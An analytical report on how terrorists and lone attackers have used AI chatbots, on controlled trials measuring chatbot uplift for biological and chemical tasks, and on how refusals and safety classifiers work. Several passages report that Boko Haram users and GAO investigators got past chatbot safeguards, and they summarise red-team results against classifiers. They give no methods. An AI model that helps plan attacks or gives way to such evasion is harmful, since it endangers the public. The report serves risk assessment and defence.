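Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, a summary of the study, says fighters used chatbots before, during and after operations. They asked the chatbots to identify captured military equipment, help with faulty weapons and explosives, suggest tactics, and explain afterwards what had gone wrong. They also asked about ordinary matters such as vehicle repair and logistics, which a chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse.

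Former members of the Islamic State faction said that foreign operatives visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders in using AI, and that one session had 30 to 50 people. The rival faction received training through other jihadist contacts. Both factions set up specialist AI teams, which had between five and 20 members, according to ASIS International. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or an AI team, which sent back the answers.

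Chatbots refused some requests, but former members said the refusals were manageable. Trained users found ways around them or asked their trainers for help. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved considerably since 2024, and the study did not test current safeguards. The models have improved too, so neither the group's successes nor its difficulties in 2024 are a reliable guide to what it could do now.

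#### What the chatbots contributed

Former members said AI had helped the group make more powerful explosives and coordinate its attacks better. One recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on one operation and lost 60. The fighter said the group learned with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

The chatbot may have recommended smaller units, but losing 60 people was also a strong reason to reconsider tactics, and the foreign trainers who brought the laptops could have suggested the change themselves. The claim about explosives is hard to assess for the same reason, because Boko Haram had years of experience with bombs before it had chatbots. An interview can't separate the chatbot's contribution from that of the trainers or the group's own experience. According to HSToday's summary, the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that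 AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

The broader account is believable because members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, and because Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, which helped build the trust such interviews require (MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026)). But technical specialists would have seen more of the AI work than most fighters did, and people who received special training may overrate its importance. The study still makes a convincing case that the group used chatbots systematically. That alone contradicts what HSToday calls the prevailing view, that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mainly for propaganda.

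### Plots and attacks by individuals

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has looked for similar evidence in Europe and North America. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published on 28 October 2026, covers violent plots in which generative AI played an operational role and excludes propaganda. It reports "at least eleven" plots since the beginning of 2025, but also reports analysing twelve. One of the twelve could fall outside the period or the definition, but "about a dozen" is safer than either figure.

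When a plot first becomes public, little may be known about how the suspect used AI. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the "potential planning" of it. That allegation makes the case relevant to a discussion of AI and terrorism, but it doesn't specify what the teenager asked or received.

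Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, keeps a broader tracker, which lists more than 30 cases involving 11 AI tools and 70 deaths. The deaths occurred in attacks connected with the use of AI, so the figure is not a count of deaths caused by AI. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the organisation also found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion at New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025. This links the cell to the chatbot, but the cell could still have got the knowledge it used from another source.

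#### Las Vegas and New Orleans

On 1 January 2025 a US Army special forces soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and related purchases, and the local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given information already available online and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

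Both statements can be true. ChatGPT may have saved the soldier time by collecting public information in one place. But a soldier with years of special forces training is like the professional pastry cook in the earlier example, who gains almost nothing from the chatbot. The FBI described the death as a suicide, so whether the case counts as a terrorist plot depends on the definition of terrorism used.

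On the same day, an attacker inspired by Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. MEMRI included the attack in its report on AI because the attacker had used Meta's smart glasses, which have AI features, in preparing and carrying it out. The FBI said he had recorded video of the area with them on an earlier visit. An ordinary camera could have recorded the same video, and the attack itself needed only a truck. Readers who see the case listed under AI could easily assume that a chatbot had helped to plan it.

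#### The school attack in Finland

In May 2025 a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. According to press reports, he had used ChatGPT in preparing a manifesto and the attack. A chatbot can make a manifesto more fluent, and someone who returns to the subject over many conversations may become more committed to it. A knife attack requires very little technical knowledge, so if ChatGPT contributed much, it was probably by providing companionship or helping him organise his thoughts. Assessing that would require the full conversations and some idea of what he had intended before they began.

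Cases like this also make it harder to decide what counts as extremist use. Some young attackers have a stated ideology, some are fascinated by violence for its own sake, and many have a mixture of motives. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) therefore compares four categories of people who misuse AI, rather than covering only terrorists. That makes sense for prevention, but counting every violent young person who has used a chatbot will produce a much larger number than counting terrorist plots.

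| Case | Reported use of AI | What it contributed | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Discussed the plan with a companion chatbot | Encouragement for an existing idea | Registered; free or paid not stated |
| Boko Haram, 2023–2025 | Weapons, tactics, logistics and reviews of attacks | Gains reported by former members but not measured | Registered and paid |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Questions to ChatGPT about explosives and purchases | Public information, according to OpenAI | Not stated |
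| New Orleans, January 2025 | Smart glasses | Video that an ordinary camera could have recorded | No chatbot reported |
| Pirkkala, May 2025 | Preparing a manifesto and the attack | Not established | Not stated |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making with ChatGPT | Not established | Not stated |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged use in planning | Not public | Not stated |

### Free, paid or unregistered

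The Boko Haram study gives by far the clearest picture of how extremists obtained access. Islamic State supplied paid subscriptions and encrypted laptops, according to ASIS International. The AI teams managed accounts on several platforms with help from contacts outside Nigeria. This doesn't resemble anonymous free use, and requiring a sign-up form or payment would not have stopped people who already had accounts and paid subscriptions.

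The group had practical reasons to pay for a subscription. Subscribers usually get stronger models, and account holders can keep their earlier conversations, which matters to a team that works on the same problem for weeks. Users with the most ambitious plans therefore have the strongest reasons to register.

A provider can't always identify a chatbot's user from the payment, since someone in another country may be paying for a fighter in a camp. But the payment is tied to an account that the provider can close. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts and block related ones when it detects misuse.

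Much less is known about individual attackers. Reports on the Las Vegas and Pirkkala attacks name ChatGPT, but the attackers could have used a subscription, a free account or the site without signing in. Settling the dispute over registration requires knowing which, though the distinction matters little to reporters, or to prosecutors who already have the conversations.

Extremists may also use chatbots without an account, but those cases are harder to discover and less likely to enter a tracker. Investigators can find a saved conversation in an account long after it took place, whereas an unregistered conversation may leave only traces in a browser. Account records can also lead people to ask whether a provider should have acted sooner, as happened after the shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada in February 2026. So far, the public record contains strong evidence of misuse by paying customers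 but almost no usable evidence about unregistered visitors.

### The case for scepticism

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI, and some of them documented it early, but they doubt that it has changed terrorism much. Adam Hadley, who founded and heads Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation that runs the tracker, has said that terrorists are using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities".

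History supports the sceptics. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new media, from mass newspapers to television and social media, because they want an audience. They have been more conservative about weapons. A cheap, familiar and reliable method obviously appeals to someone who may get only one attempt. Governments worried in the 2000s about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later about devastating cyberattacks, while attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

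Terrorists tend to adopt a technology only when it solves a problem they have. Chatbots meet some of their requirements because they are cheap and easy to use, but they can give wrong answers, may record what users ask, and require an internet connection. In Chad, one of the countries where Boko Haram operates, only about 13 percent of people were online in 2025. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorists will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools and use them opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

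*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 reports by counter-terrorism and intelligence services in 23 EU countries and found that the overall threat was persistent but had not fundamentally changed. Two of the team also worked on ICCT's analysis of AI-assisted plots, which describes AI as a fast-growing feature of terrorism. The two findings are compatible, since plotters can change their tools while the number and severity of attacks stay about the same. But most of the official reports dated from 2025, so they cannot rule out an effect from the models of 2026.

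#### Why more cases would not prove an effect

A rapidly growing list of cases would not show that chatbots were causing attacks or making them deadlier. Suppose police examine the devices of 100 plotters each year, and plotters are as likely to use chatbots as everyone else. If the share of the population using chatbots rises from 20 to 60 percent, the number of plotters found to use them will rise from 20 to 60. The count of "AI-assisted" plots would triple even if chatbots had never given a plotter any useful help.

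Something like this must be happening to some extent, because chatbots have become so common. Police have learned to look for chatbot conversations, and reporters to ask about them. Each of these changes would lengthen the list even if plotters behaved as before. The list also misses some cases, since police don't publish everything they find and some conversations are never recovered.

A better test would compare plotters who used chatbots with similar plotters who did not, to see whether the chatbot users got further, moved faster or did more damage. Neither ICCT's dozen plots nor the tracker allows that comparison, because both include only cases that involve AI. The comparison would also be difficult because younger and more technically confident plotters are probably more likely to use chatbots, and they may differ in other ways that affect the outcome.

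In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that four leading chatbots had produced viable attack plans for its investigators, who were posing as terrorists, as Juelich notes. Such tests give evidence of what chatbots will provide, and controlled trials can measure how much that help improves performance on a task, but neither can establish what real plotters have gained.

Exaggerating the threat from AI is also harmful, because a security service that devotes money and attention to imagined catastrophes has less of both for knife and vehicle attacks and for people already under investigation. This is a sound argument about priorities, but a weaker reason to leave a chatbot's safeguard unrepaired, because the chatbot companies would pay for most of the repairs.

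### How small gains could matter to a lone attacker

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that even if chatbots only make existing tasks easier, several small improvements can make a serious difference to someone who works alone.

Suppose a complicated plot has five stages, all of which have to succeed, and an unaided plotter has a 60 percent chance at each. The chance of completing the whole plot is 0.6⁵, or 7.8 percent. If a chatbot raises the chance at every stage to 70 percent, the total more than doubles to 16.8 percent, even though the improvement at each stage is modest.

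That example overstates the chatbot's effect, because a chatbot can't help equally with every stage. It may explain something the plotter doesn't understand, but it can't obtain materials, and many people lose their nerve. If it raises the chance of success at only two of the five stages, the overall chance rises from 7.8 to 10.6 percent. That is still an increase of more than a third, and across many plots it could mean additional attacks. The calculation also treats the stages as independent, but a confident wrong answer at one stage could ruin all the later ones.

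Juelich's report, as quoted by ASIS International, argues that parallel improvements enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". This is a stronger claim than the one in HSToday's summary, which stresses that the study does not claim AI made new attacks possible. Such a combined effect is plausible, but the interviews can't establish how much of it came from AI.

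The argument is stronger for individuals than for groups. Boko Haram members can take questions to commanders, specialists and foreign trainers. A lone attacker has nobody to ask, or has to approach strangers online, some of whom may be undercover officers. A chatbot can partly replace such colleagues, and using one may feel safer than asking strangers. Lone attackers also have no local supporters to lose, which is a risk that restrains organised groups.

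This matters in countries where most plotters act alone. Hall wrote that lone actors, drawn in through the internet, "now dominate" the terrorist threat in Great Britain. A year later, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) described much the same pattern, including lone-actor plots, personal grievances and the involvement of children and young people. A patient, always available adviser could make the most difference to these people, who are much less likely than Boko Haram to have someone else arrange chatbot access for them.

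But lone attackers often choose methods that require almost no expertise. Someone who drives a vehicle into a crowd is already almost certain to succeed at the stages that depend on knowledge, so a chatbot can hardly improve those odds. A chatbot would be most useful to someone who has the will and patience for a more complicated attack and lacks only the knowledge. There may be few such people, and their number can't be determined from a list of plots that mention AI.

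## How much help a chatbot adds in controlled trials

Researchers measure uplift, or how much a chatbot helps, by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use a chatbot. In trials since 2025, people with a chatbot have written clearly better plans and answered far more questions correctly than people with only the internet. The one large trial in a real laboratory found no gain in the number of people who finished the work, but so few finished that it could have missed a sizeable effect. All of these trials concern biology or chemistry, so they are only indirect evidence about the bomb, knife and vehicle attacks that make up most terrorist plots.

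### How a trial measures uplift

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the chatbot at random, so the chatbot group isn't simply the more technically confident one. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. The comparison group can use search engines and websites, because a person without a chatbot would still have those. Markers shouldn't know which group produced the work, since they may mark the chatbot group generously if they expect the chatbot to help. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so no trial can rule out that some try harder, or give up sooner, for that reason.

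If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with the chatbot and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, there are two ways to state the uplift:

difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Among the home bakers described earlier, nine in ten succeeded with the chatbot and seven in ten without it, a difference of 20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.29. If a chatbot raised success at some very hard task from 1 to 3 percent, the ratio would be 3 but the difference only 2 points. Readers need both figures because a ratio alone can make a rare event sound common, and a small difference can hide a tripling of the danger.

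Hard tasks also cause a statistical problem because few people succeed at them. Suppose two of 20 people succeed with a chatbot and one of 20 succeeds without it. The chatbot appears to double the success rate. But if it made no difference and three people were going to succeed anyway, there was an even chance that at least two of them would be assigned to the chatbot group.

A trial that found no benefit from the chatbot would prove just as little. If the chatbot doubled the chance of success from 5 to 10 percent, the chatbot group would still do no better than the other group in about 39 percent of trials this size. Researchers would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that doubling by the usual statistical standard. No published trial of biological risk has been nearly that large.

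Researchers usually report a 95 percent interval, roughly the range of ratios consistent with the data. If the range includes 1, the chatbot may have had no effect.

### The first trials

RAND, a research organisation, and OpenAI each published one of the first well-known trials in early 2024. Walsh (2024) wrote in March that nobody had yet reported a case of biological misuse involving AI, which left experiments as the main way to study the risk. RAND's 2023 experiment found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot and those written with only the internet, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). OpenAI found at most a mild gain from GPT-4. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

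In 2024 Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic procedures. It found no sign that the chatbot helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet, so there was little room for a chatbot to improve the results. Anthropic concluded that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle to beginners than many experts had assumed.

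### Written plans by novices

Anthropic changed its policy because of the result of a trial of written plans. It described the trial in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document on capabilities and safety tests published with the model in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

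The internet group averaged 25 percent of the available marks. People with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent and people with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, which is 2.53 times the internet group's score. The 38-point gap between the Opus 4 and internet groups is about three times the 13-point margin of error Anthropic gave for each group, so it is unlikely to be luck. Anthropic calls this a controlled trial but does not mention random assignment or blind marking in its description.

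The 2.53 is a ratio of marks, not of successful weapons. Every participant's plan, with or without Claude, contained at least one critical failure, so neither group produced a successful plan if success means avoiding such failures.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but close enough that Anthropic felt it could not rule out that risk, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. A ratio of 5 was impossible in this trial because the internet group averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

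Few other companies were running trials like this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and listed such trials only for Anthropic.

### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-designed trial so far, which ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that used harmless material and together resembled the process of making a virus. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training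 in using chatbots, and the only other teaching they received was on safety. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups so that the staff who tested them could not tell whose they were.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots may have cut the success rate by about three quarters, multiplied it by about two and a half, or had no effect.

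Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial assuming that 18.8 percent would finish without a chatbot and 40.4 percent with one. Far fewer did, and at the actual rates the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The trial therefore doesn't prove that chatbots are no help in a laboratory.

The other measures mostly favoured the chatbot group. In growing cells, the task with the most successes, 68.8 percent succeeded with a chatbot and 55.3 percent without, and the chatbot group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the chatbot group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. After the trial, the team combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which put the ratio of success with a chatbot to success without one at about 1.4 for a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because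 the team had not planned this analysis in advance, it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest gain is a better reading of the whole trial than no gain.

### Novices answering questions on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported a much larger effect. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They randomly assigned the 47 who had scientific training to work with or without chatbots. The other ten, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions from task to task.

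Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a big effect. The interval for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

On three of the four question sets for which experts' scores were available, novices with chatbots also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, though, so some of the novices' advantage may have come from having more time. On many of the tests, the models did better alone than when novices used them. The novices evidently didn't know when to trust the models' answers.

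### Experts, and the newest models

Anthropic has since concentrated on whether its models help people who already know the field. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, published in late 2025, it reported a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for a difficult virology task. Those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet, just below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as an important warning. The ratio in earlier trials was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

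The experts in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, and those in the Opus 4 trial had two. The extra time also helped the internet group. The published figures imply that its average rose from about 27 to 34 percent. Measured against the earlier internet group, Opus 4.5 would have scored about 2.4. That comparison would be unfair because only the Opus 4.5 group would have had the extra days, but it shows how easily a change in conditions can move a result across a warning line.

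Anthropic ran another virology protocol trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released to selected partners in April 2026. People with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for people with only the internet, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's card. Anthropic had set its warning line for Opus 4.5 at 4.5 failures out of a possible 18. If it used the same marking scheme for both models, Mythos Preview crossed that line.

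Later evidence is more limited. In June 2026, Anthropic described a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven PhD chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic called the model's uplift significant but didn't give the two groups' scores. In a group of three, one unusually good or bad chemist can change the average a lot. In a second trial, five teams planned biological scenarios, but every team had the model, so there was no comparison group.

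Anthropic also paired biologists with AI specialists for a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. The pairs finished in 16 hours. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but every pair had the model, so the time saved was not measured. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, the pairs with a plant-disease specialist did slightly better. Five or six pairs are too few to show which result is typical.

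MCNAIR's external *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urged Anthropic to scale up its tests with human participants and to work with third parties. Automated tests can't easily replace tests with people, because a test can't show which new model is more dangerous once they all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models soon approach perfect scores on most multiple-choice biology tests.

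| Trial | Participants | Task | Internet only | With chatbot | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | 8 people | Basic laboratory work | Did well | Did well | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Novices, 8–10 per group | Written plan | 25% of marks | 63% of marks | 2.53 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 6.6% finished | 5.2% finished | 0.79 |
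| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct | About 3.5 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD-level experts | Written protocol | About 34% of marks | 67% of marks | 1.97 |
| *Claude Mythos Preview* | Not stated | Written protocol | 11.6 critical failures | 4.3 critical failures | Not comparable |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | 10 PhD chemists | Chemistry scenario | Not given | Not given | "Significant" |

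### Why the results differ

The laboratory trial and the computer-based study both tested novices with models from around the middle of 2025 and compared them with people who had the internet. The age of the models therefore can't explain why the laboratory trial found a ratio of 0.79 and the computer-based study found about 3.5. Safeguards can't explain the difference either, because Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers in the laboratory trial, while Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on in the computer-based study, which should have reduced the uplift they found.

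The most likely explanation is that the work was physical. Growing cells depends partly on knowledge that people pick up by watching and doing, such as what a healthy dish of cells looks like. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The chatbots gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often recommended the wrong materials for another. People with chatbots sent in their first orders sooner, but their orders were not correct more often. By the end of the eight weeks, people with chatbots found them less useful than they had in week two, while people without them believed more strongly than before that a chatbot would have helped.

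The length of a trial probably matters too. Over eight weeks, someone with only a search engine can read widely, fail and try again, and catch up with someone who got a quick answer from a chatbot on the first day. A trial that lasts an afternoon will therefore tend to find more uplift than one that lasts eight weeks, and which is more realistic depends on how patient the plotter is.

Experts seem to have less to learn from a chatbot, but also to be better at getting good answers from it and noticing bad ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped users more when they already knew more, and testers of Mythos 5.1 reported that people who could challenge its mistakes caught them, while others left them in their work. Opus 4 raised novices' marks by a factor of 2.53 and experts' by 1.82, but the two groups had different tasks, so comparing these figures doesn't establish which group gains more.

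Newer models have given more help in nearly every comparison. In the novice planning trials, the ratio was 1.53 with Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 with Opus 4. The laboratory result comes from models that are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case. Nobody has published a repeat with the models of late 2026, though that would probably be the most useful trial to run.

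Most of these trials also removed some or all safeguards to test what the models could do. Public chatbot users would get less help than the participants did, to the extent that the safeguards work.

### Whether the information is already online

Companies often respond to alarming tests and incidents by saying that the chatbot only repeated public information. OpenAI did so after the Las Vegas explosion. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic gave a similar answer in April 2026 when scientists shared worrying chatbot conversations about biology, and added that the outputs did not enable real-world harm.

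The trials can test this objection because the comparison groups had internet access. If public information were all that mattered, people with and without a chatbot should have done about equally well. Their results clearly differed on written plans and computer-based problems. The laboratory evidence does not rule out the objection, because its main result is compatible with no uplift.

For one problem in Zhang and colleagues' study, the team gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having a chatbot disappeared. Participants scored an average of 0.53 with a chatbot and 0.58 without. This fits the idea that much of the uplift comes from finding and selecting information, so a chatbot may have little left to add once someone has the right document. The evidence is weak, however, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused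 to help.

The US Government Accountability Office came to a similar view after covertly testing ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which required getting past their safeguards first. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, but each chatbot turned it into viable attack plans in less than 12 hours, when the work would otherwise have taken weeks or months. GAO measured the chatbots' times but describes no second team that did the same work with a search engine, so the figure of weeks or months is an estimate.

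Saving time can matter even if the information is the same. Suppose someone researching a difficult project has a 5 percent chance of giving up after each evening of reading. If the research takes 40 evenings, only 13 percent of such people will finish. If a chatbot cuts it to four evenings, 81 percent will. The real effect would be smaller, since people who give up easily while reading would often give up later as well. But a shorter search also gives friends, family and the police less time to notice.

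Another reply is that a chatbot can do things a web page can't, such as troubleshooting. Anthropic adds that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that an advanced model may guide people to what is reliable. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) similarly says the risk comes from the way a chatbot collects and orders public facts and makes the user more confident. But the paper also describes a plot to make a toxin that Indian police broke up in November 2025. The main suspect, a doctor, had used both search engines and a chatbot to look into materials and suppliers, but had still not managed to produce the toxin.

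Anthropic's position has changed. In August 2026, it wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its model could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". That statement is hard to reconcile with the companies' answer in April, although it concerns a newer model. It fits better with the tests of Mythos 5, the version of the same model without the public safeguards. Reviewers found that Mythos 5 seldom had original ideas but was very good at combining published knowledge from different fields. A person can't look up such a combination, even if every part of it is online.

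The objection is therefore correct about most of the content, but the chatbot still adds something. The objection is strongest for questions with a single answer that a search engine would return at once, and it gets weaker as the task requires more selection, adaptation and troubleshooting.

### What a trial of conventional attack planning would need

None of these trials measured how much a chatbot helps with the kinds of attack terrorists usually attempt. GAO's test appears to be the closest, but it had no comparison group. A controlled trial would be feasible, though awkward to design.

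A controlled trial of how much chatbots help attackers would need harmless tasks with the same structure as the real ones. Researchers can't ask volunteers to plan a bombing, but they could ask them to assess the security of a building whose owner has agreed, organise a complicated event on a small budget, or repair an unfamiliar machine. These tasks call for research, logistics and troubleshooting, the kinds of help that fighters and plotters have sought from chatbots. Specialists who didn't know who had used a chatbot would mark the results, and the researchers would record how long people took and how many gave up.

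The participants should resemble lone plotters more than biology students do. They would have no relevant training and would work alone for weeks instead of an afternoon. They still wouldn't share a plotter's motives, which may affect how long someone persists with a search engine.

A trial meant to inform a decision about access would need at least three groups. One would have only the internet, another a public chatbot with its normal safeguards, and a third the same model without them. The difference in results between the first two would measure the uplift available to the public, and the difference between the last two would measure how much uplift the safeguards prevent. A fourth group with an open-weight model would help to estimate marginal risk, because some people would turn to such models if the public chatbots closed. To study registration, the researchers could add a group using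 the smaller model that visitors get without an account.

The trial would also have to be large. In the earlier example of a five-stage plot, a chatbot raised the chance of success at each stage from 60 to 70 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase at a single stage, researchers would need about 356 people per group, or more than 1,400 for four groups, which is over nine times as many as took part in the laboratory trial. For the simplest attacks, even a trial that large would be wasted effort, because nearly everyone in the internet group would succeed at the planning, as everyone did in Anthropic's first pilot.

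## How refusals and filters work, and how they held in tests

In tests, chatbots have usually refused to help people who openly said they wanted to cause harm, but they have done much worse against testers who kept trying. In spring 2026, US government investigators got past the safeguards of all four most used chatbots.

### The layers a request meets

Most people who ask a chatbot how to get into a locked garden shed have lost a key, but a few want to steal a bicycle. The chatbot's provider can intervene when the request arrives, when the model decides how to answer, and before the user sees the answer. It can also apply stricter rules to some users than to others. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) points out that all these controls are optional, so a user's protection depends on which ones the provider has switched on.

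A classifier may check the request first. It estimates how likely the request is to be harmful, and if the estimate is too high, the chatbot blocks the request before it reaches the main model. This is quick, but the shed question alone gives almost no information about the person asking.

If the request gets through, the model can still refuse it. Developers train it to refuse much as they train it on users' ratings. They collect risky requests, produce good and bad answers to each, and train the model to prefer the good ones. A good answer to the shed question might suggest a locksmith, but if the user has already mentioned the neighbour's new bicycle, which suggests theft, a good answer is a refusal. Some developers also train the model to check requests against written rules, or to give a safe partial answer instead of refusing outright.

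Unlike a filter that checks a single message, the model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse. But Steel and colleagues cite research suggesting that refusal training mainly shapes the opening words of an answer, and that its effect weakens in long conversations.

Another classifier may check the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through. This catches some harmful answers to requests that looked innocent.

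Outsiders often can't tell which of these layers a chatbot has. Meta and Google publish classifiers for other developers to use, but according to Steel and colleagues, neither discloses whether it uses them in its own chatbot, Meta AI or Gemini. Anthropic discloses that it runs classifiers on its public product.

### Stricter rules for some users

Providers apply stricter rules mainly to teenagers and to people whose conversations suggest a risk of violence. None of the four products that Steel and colleagues examined (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI) verifies age at sign-up. Since January 2026, OpenAI has estimated whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as stated age, account age and the time of day the person uses the account. It applies teen settings if the user appears to be a minor or the estimate is uncertain, and adults can remove these settings with a selfie or an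 identity document. None of the four companies publishes the error rate of its age estimates.

OpenAI announced further restrictions on 30 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the attackers, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously when someone's recent chats show warning signs. OpenAI is working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

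The limits on past attacks apply even to details available elsewhere online. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI had defended ChatGPT's answers by saying the information was already public. The new rule implies that a chatbot can do harm by collecting public facts. Historians and reporters will also lose some useful answers because of it.

Rules that depend on recent chats need a record of those chats. For an unregistered visitor, the provider may have only the current conversation.

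### Missed harm and blocked questions

A classifier gives each request or answer a score, and the provider sets the threshold at which to block. A low threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. Raising it reduces complaints but lets more harmful requests through.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports figures on the trade-off between blocking harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The company wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it called a constitution. It used a language model to generate many examples from the list, and trained one classifier for requests and another for answers. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version and found no single method that worked on all the forbidden questions. But that version refused too many harmless questions to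 be practical.

Anthropic then tested an improved version of the classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get past them. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised the share of refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little computing power. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, which reads each answer in the context of the conversation. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05 percent of real traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attacks by testers.

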